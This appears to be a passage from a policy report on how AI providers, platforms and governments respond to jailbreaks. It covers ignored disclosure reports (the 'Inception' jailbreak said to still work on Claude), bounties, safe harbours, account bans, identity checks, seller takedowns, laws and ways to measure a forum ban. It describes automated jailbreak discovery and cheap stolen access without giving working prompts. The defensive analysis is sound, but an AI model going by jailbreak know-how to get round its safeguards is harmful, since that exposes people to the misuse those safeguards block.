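In December 2026, a researcher made a new complaint about Inception, one of the two jailbreaks. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site, the researcher had told Anthropic about two jailbreaks and Anthropic had marked them as resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher also said that Anthropic hadn't answered further reports.

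The researcher is almost certainly Dave Kuszmar, whom the CERT Coordination Center credits with reporting Inception. The Greek article links to an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) attributes that essay to Kuszmar. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly by 5 December.

If Kuszmar is right, a jailbreak that Anthropic learned of in March 2025 worked 21 months later. It may not have worked for that whole time, since Anthropic could have blocked it on one model and failed to check a later one. A provider can guard against this by keeping every reported jailbreak and testing each new model against all of them before release, which takes far less work than finding new jailbreaks.

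Others have made similar complaints. Malinor, an independent researcher, reported a flaw to Anthropic in February 2026 and published a record of the process after 94 days without a useful response, according to ClawdBytes (2026). Malinor had tried 14 channels, including regulators. Another researcher released full details of a Claude jailbreak after several messages over 27 days went unacknowledged, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude models show jailbreak vulnerabilities, exfiltrate data*.

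These three accounts all come from the people complaining, and small websites relayed them. People who get a quick reply have less reason to write about it, so the complaints can't show how often Anthropic ignores reports. They do show how a slow response can turn a private report into a public jailbreak. They may also discourage other people from reporting, even for a bounty, if those people doubt that anyone will read the email.

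Anthropic announced in June 2026 that a team would monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day. Its bounty for Fable 5 covers hacking-related jailbreaks, so it may not cover one that produces instructions for making drugs. Providers could answer many of these complaints by publishing how many reports they receive and how long they typically take to send a first reply and to fix the problem.

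Researchers may also stay silent because they fear punishment. According to PiunikaWeb, X's terms have forbidden jailbreaking and "prompt engineering" meant to override its safety controls since 15 January 2026, and X can close the accounts of people who break the terms. Under that wording, a researcher who tests Grok without permission could lose the account they need for the work.

A legal safe harbour would remove some of this risk. Under a safe harbour, the company promises not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules, such as using only their own accounts, stopping once they have demonstrated the problem and reporting it privately. Offenders could claim to be researchers after being caught, but a company can limit this by protecting only people who reported the jailbreak before the company contacted them. A safe harbour costs little, but there is no good evidence yet on how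 many researchers would report a jailbreak because of one.

### Banning accounts and checking identity

A filter usually checks one request or conversation, but a provider can look for patterns across everything an account does. This can catch people while they are still developing a jailbreak. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated attack that improves by trial and error, using only the model's responses. A month earlier, Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing. CNAS describes the new method as the start of an era in which jailbreaks are easier to discover. But trial and error requires many forbidden requests, and a provider can notice an account that keeps sending them.

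Closing the account makes misuse more expensive. Suppose an offender buys stolen access for $4, the price in the tutorial that the forum member Trim posted. Access costs $1 a day if the provider takes four days to notice, but $24 a day if it takes four hours, because the offender then needs six accounts a day. Replacing each account also takes the offender time.

Providers' reports don't show how well banning accounts works. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for hacking describes what the users did before they were banned, but not whether they came back. A thousand bans could mean that a provider stopped 1,000 people, or that it banned the same 50 people 20 times each. Providers could estimate how many banned users return by checking new accounts for the same payment details, devices or unusual prompts.

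Identity checks would make it harder for banned users to return. CNAS lists restricting access to verified users as a possible response to a serious jailbreak. Verification could also help honest users. Fable 5's filters are meant to block penetration testing, and Anthropic expects to keep blocking it until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Security testers who could prove their identity and show a client's permission would then be able to get help.

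Even a large provider may lack such checks. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Checking millions of people's documents would be expensive and would create a valuable target for thieves. It would also exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Offenders could respond by using stolen verified accounts, though these would probably cost more than $4.

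### Cutting off sellers

Police needed court orders and cooperation between several countries to seize booters. An AI company can damage a wrapper service by closing its account, if it can find that account among millions. Researchers can help find the account by subscribing to the service and sending a distinctive phrase through it, which the company can look for in its records.

Providers and their customers can also reduce the supply of stolen access. If a company restricts its API key to its own servers, a thief who copies only the key can't use it. A spending limit would restrict how much a buyer could use a stolen key that lacks this protection. These precautions don't depend on recognising a jailbreak, so rewording a prompt won't get round them.

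Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139 is the best-known legal action against sellers. Microsoft reported that the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on, and that some members began blaming one another after the case became public. This suggests the lawsuit disrupted the group and damaged trust between its members. Microsoft hasn't shown how many customers stopped making forbidden images or how many found another supplier.

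The booter studies suggest that the effects of such a case may fade within weeks unless the action reaches the main suppliers. AI companies are often the main suppliers for wrappers, which gives defenders an advantage they didn't have with booters. But sellers can switch to open-weight models, as the makers of Luciferus appear to have done.

### What the law can reach

A law against publishing jailbreaks would be hard to write because the same sentence might appear in a research paper, a novelist's complaint about an overly restrictive chatbot and a fraudster's tutorial. A law that covered all three would punish many people who had done no harm. If the law required criminal intent, it would be difficult to enforce against anonymous users on Discord.

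Laws can target harmful products instead. An EU ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers apps based on their purpose, so prosecutors don't have to argue about whether an app uses a jailbreak, an uncensored model or a mainstream model with weak safeguards. The ban could make these apps harder to advertise and sell. It will do less to stop people who run models at home, like the 4chan users who made images of Olympic athletes. The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects.

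X's rule against jailbreaking shows the weakness of the other approach. Even perfect enforcement would not have prevented the sexualised pictures that Grok had produced in the preceding weeks, because the users who asked for them had no safeguard to bypass.

The US government went further in June 2026 by restricting the model itself. CNAS describes the export-control order on Fable 5 as the first use of such powers against an AI model. The public lost access for 19 days. The order may have led Anthropic to improve its filter sooner, but it also stopped all legitimate use of the model in response to a technique that had apparently not been posted publicly. Anyone who wanted the same help could try another company's model.

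CNAS argues that the government needs a permanent process for handling reported jailbreaks. Officials would collect reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try variations of it on different companies' models and judge its severity before deciding how to respond. This would address a weakness in company-by-company patching, since one report could alert every affected provider. But it would also create a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal.

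### Concentrating on the most active people

Removing the 28 most persistent accounts in JailbreakHub would have left at least 82% of its prompts, which suggests that targeting a few people is less promising than it would be if they supplied most jailbreaks. In that case, stopping them might do more than closing a forum of 229,000.

Even that is more than moderators could have achieved, because they would have had to know on the first day which accounts would last. The 28 accounts posted an average of nine prompts each, so recognising each account after its fifth prompt would have prevented only four per account, or 112 of the 1,405 prompts in the dataset (8%). Some of the users would also have returned under new names.

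A provider may gain more by working with the most inventive jailbreakers than by banning them. A well-known jailbreaker who reports new methods early gives the provider time to block them. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed already did paid security work, and Pliny held back the details of one technique for a disclosure period. Cooperation won't work with the small group who earn more by selling to criminals, and police action makes more sense for them.

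### The case for leaving jailbreaks in public

Many people who share jailbreaks break no law and want nothing worse than a violent story. Closing their forum punishes them for what a minority might do. It can also move the conversation to private groups that researchers and providers can't see. If those groups develop jailbreaks that keep working for months because nobody outside knows about them, a ban could increase the harm even if fewer people use jailbreaks.

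Public jailbreaks also let outsiders check companies' claims. A university researcher can take a prompt from Reddit and test whether a supposedly fixed model still answers it. Without public examples, the researcher would have to invent a jailbreak or trust the provider. Public sharing has helped defenders too, including the professional red team that copied Twitter users' methods.

Security researchers have long used a similar argument to defend publishing software flaws. Anthropic endorses it for ordinary vulnerabilities, reasoning that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. But jailbreaks differ from most software flaws in who has to apply the fix. Thousands of organisations may need to hear about a software flaw because each has to install the fix itself. The provider of a hosted chatbot can fix the problem for everyone, so a private report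 gives it most of what it needs.

Publishing a jailbreak is easier to justify when the provider ignores a researcher's report, when the same jailbreak affects other companies, or when businesses that build products on the model need to protect themselves. Even then, the researcher can usually describe the weakness without printing a working prompt. Publishing is hardest to justify for an open-weight model because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded, although people deciding whether to use the model may still need to know about the weakness.

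The case for removing a post is therefore strongest when it contains a complete, working prompt that gives serious help with something like a cyberattack and that providers haven't yet blocked. Removing the post may give providers a few more days to block the prompt. Once they have, there is much less reason to keep it hidden, and making it public can help researchers test whether the fix lasts. Closing an entire forum also removes discussions, failed prompts and harmless ones.

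### How to measure the effect of a ban

OpenAI could probably have measured what happened after Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, because it can see how people use ChatGPT. Researchers would count how many times a day people used close copies of prompts posted on the forum before the ban. For comparison, they would do the same for prompts that had appeared only on Discord.

Suppose daily use of the Reddit prompts fell from 1,000 to 600 after the ban, while use of the Discord prompts fell from 500 to 450. The 10% drop for the Discord prompts suggests that use of the Reddit prompts would also have fallen by 10% without the ban, perhaps because of the holidays or a new filter. The Reddit prompts would then have had about 900 uses a day, so the ban reduced their use by a third rather than by 40%.

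An interrupted time series could show whether that effect lasted:

log(expected daily uses) = a + b × day + c × after + d × days since ban + other events

Here "after" is 0 before the ban and 1 from then on, so *c* measures the immediate change and *d* measures how the trend changes afterwards. If *c* is −0.4 and *d* is 0.01, use falls by about a third at once and the effect wears off in 40 days. The other events would include model updates and Christmas.

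Members who moved to Discord might start using the prompts they found there, which would raise the comparison figure and make the ban look more effective than it was. The researchers should therefore also follow the accounts that had used Reddit prompts and count all their jailbreak attempts, whatever the source. A fall in that total would be much better evidence that the ban reduced misuse. Researchers would still miss people who switched to another company's model, unless several providers shared their totals.

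A platform that planned to put 20 small jailbreaking forums behind a warning page could test the effect more cleanly by choosing ten at random to go first and doing the rest two months later. A holiday or a model update would affect all 20 forums, so it would be unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups during those two months.

### The measures compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far. "Evidence" means evidence on whether a measure reduces the spread or use of jailbreaks, which is harder to show than whether a company carried it out.

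| Measure | Stage it mainly affects | Evidence | How easily people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a community | Publication and adoption | Weak: nobody has published a measurement of the Reddit ban | Easily for regulars, less so for newcomers |
| Patching known jailbreaks | Adoption and harmful use | Strong for the exact technique, weaker for later versions | Often by rewording the prompt or changing models |
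| Banning accounts | Invention and harmful use | Weak: providers don't report how many people return | Easily while stolen access is cheap |
| Verifying identity | Harmful use | Very little | With difficulty on that service, easily by using an open model |
| Bounties and private reporting | Publication | Weak: mostly individual cases | Easily, since nobody has to report |
| Legal protection for researchers | Publication | Very little | Offenders may pose as researchers |
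| Cutting off sellers | Adoption and harmful use | Moderate for booters, weak for AI services | By finding new suppliers or using open models |
| Banning harmful apps | Adoption and harmful use | Too early to judge | By running a model privately |
| Removing prolific members | Invention and publication | Weak | Easily, under a new name |
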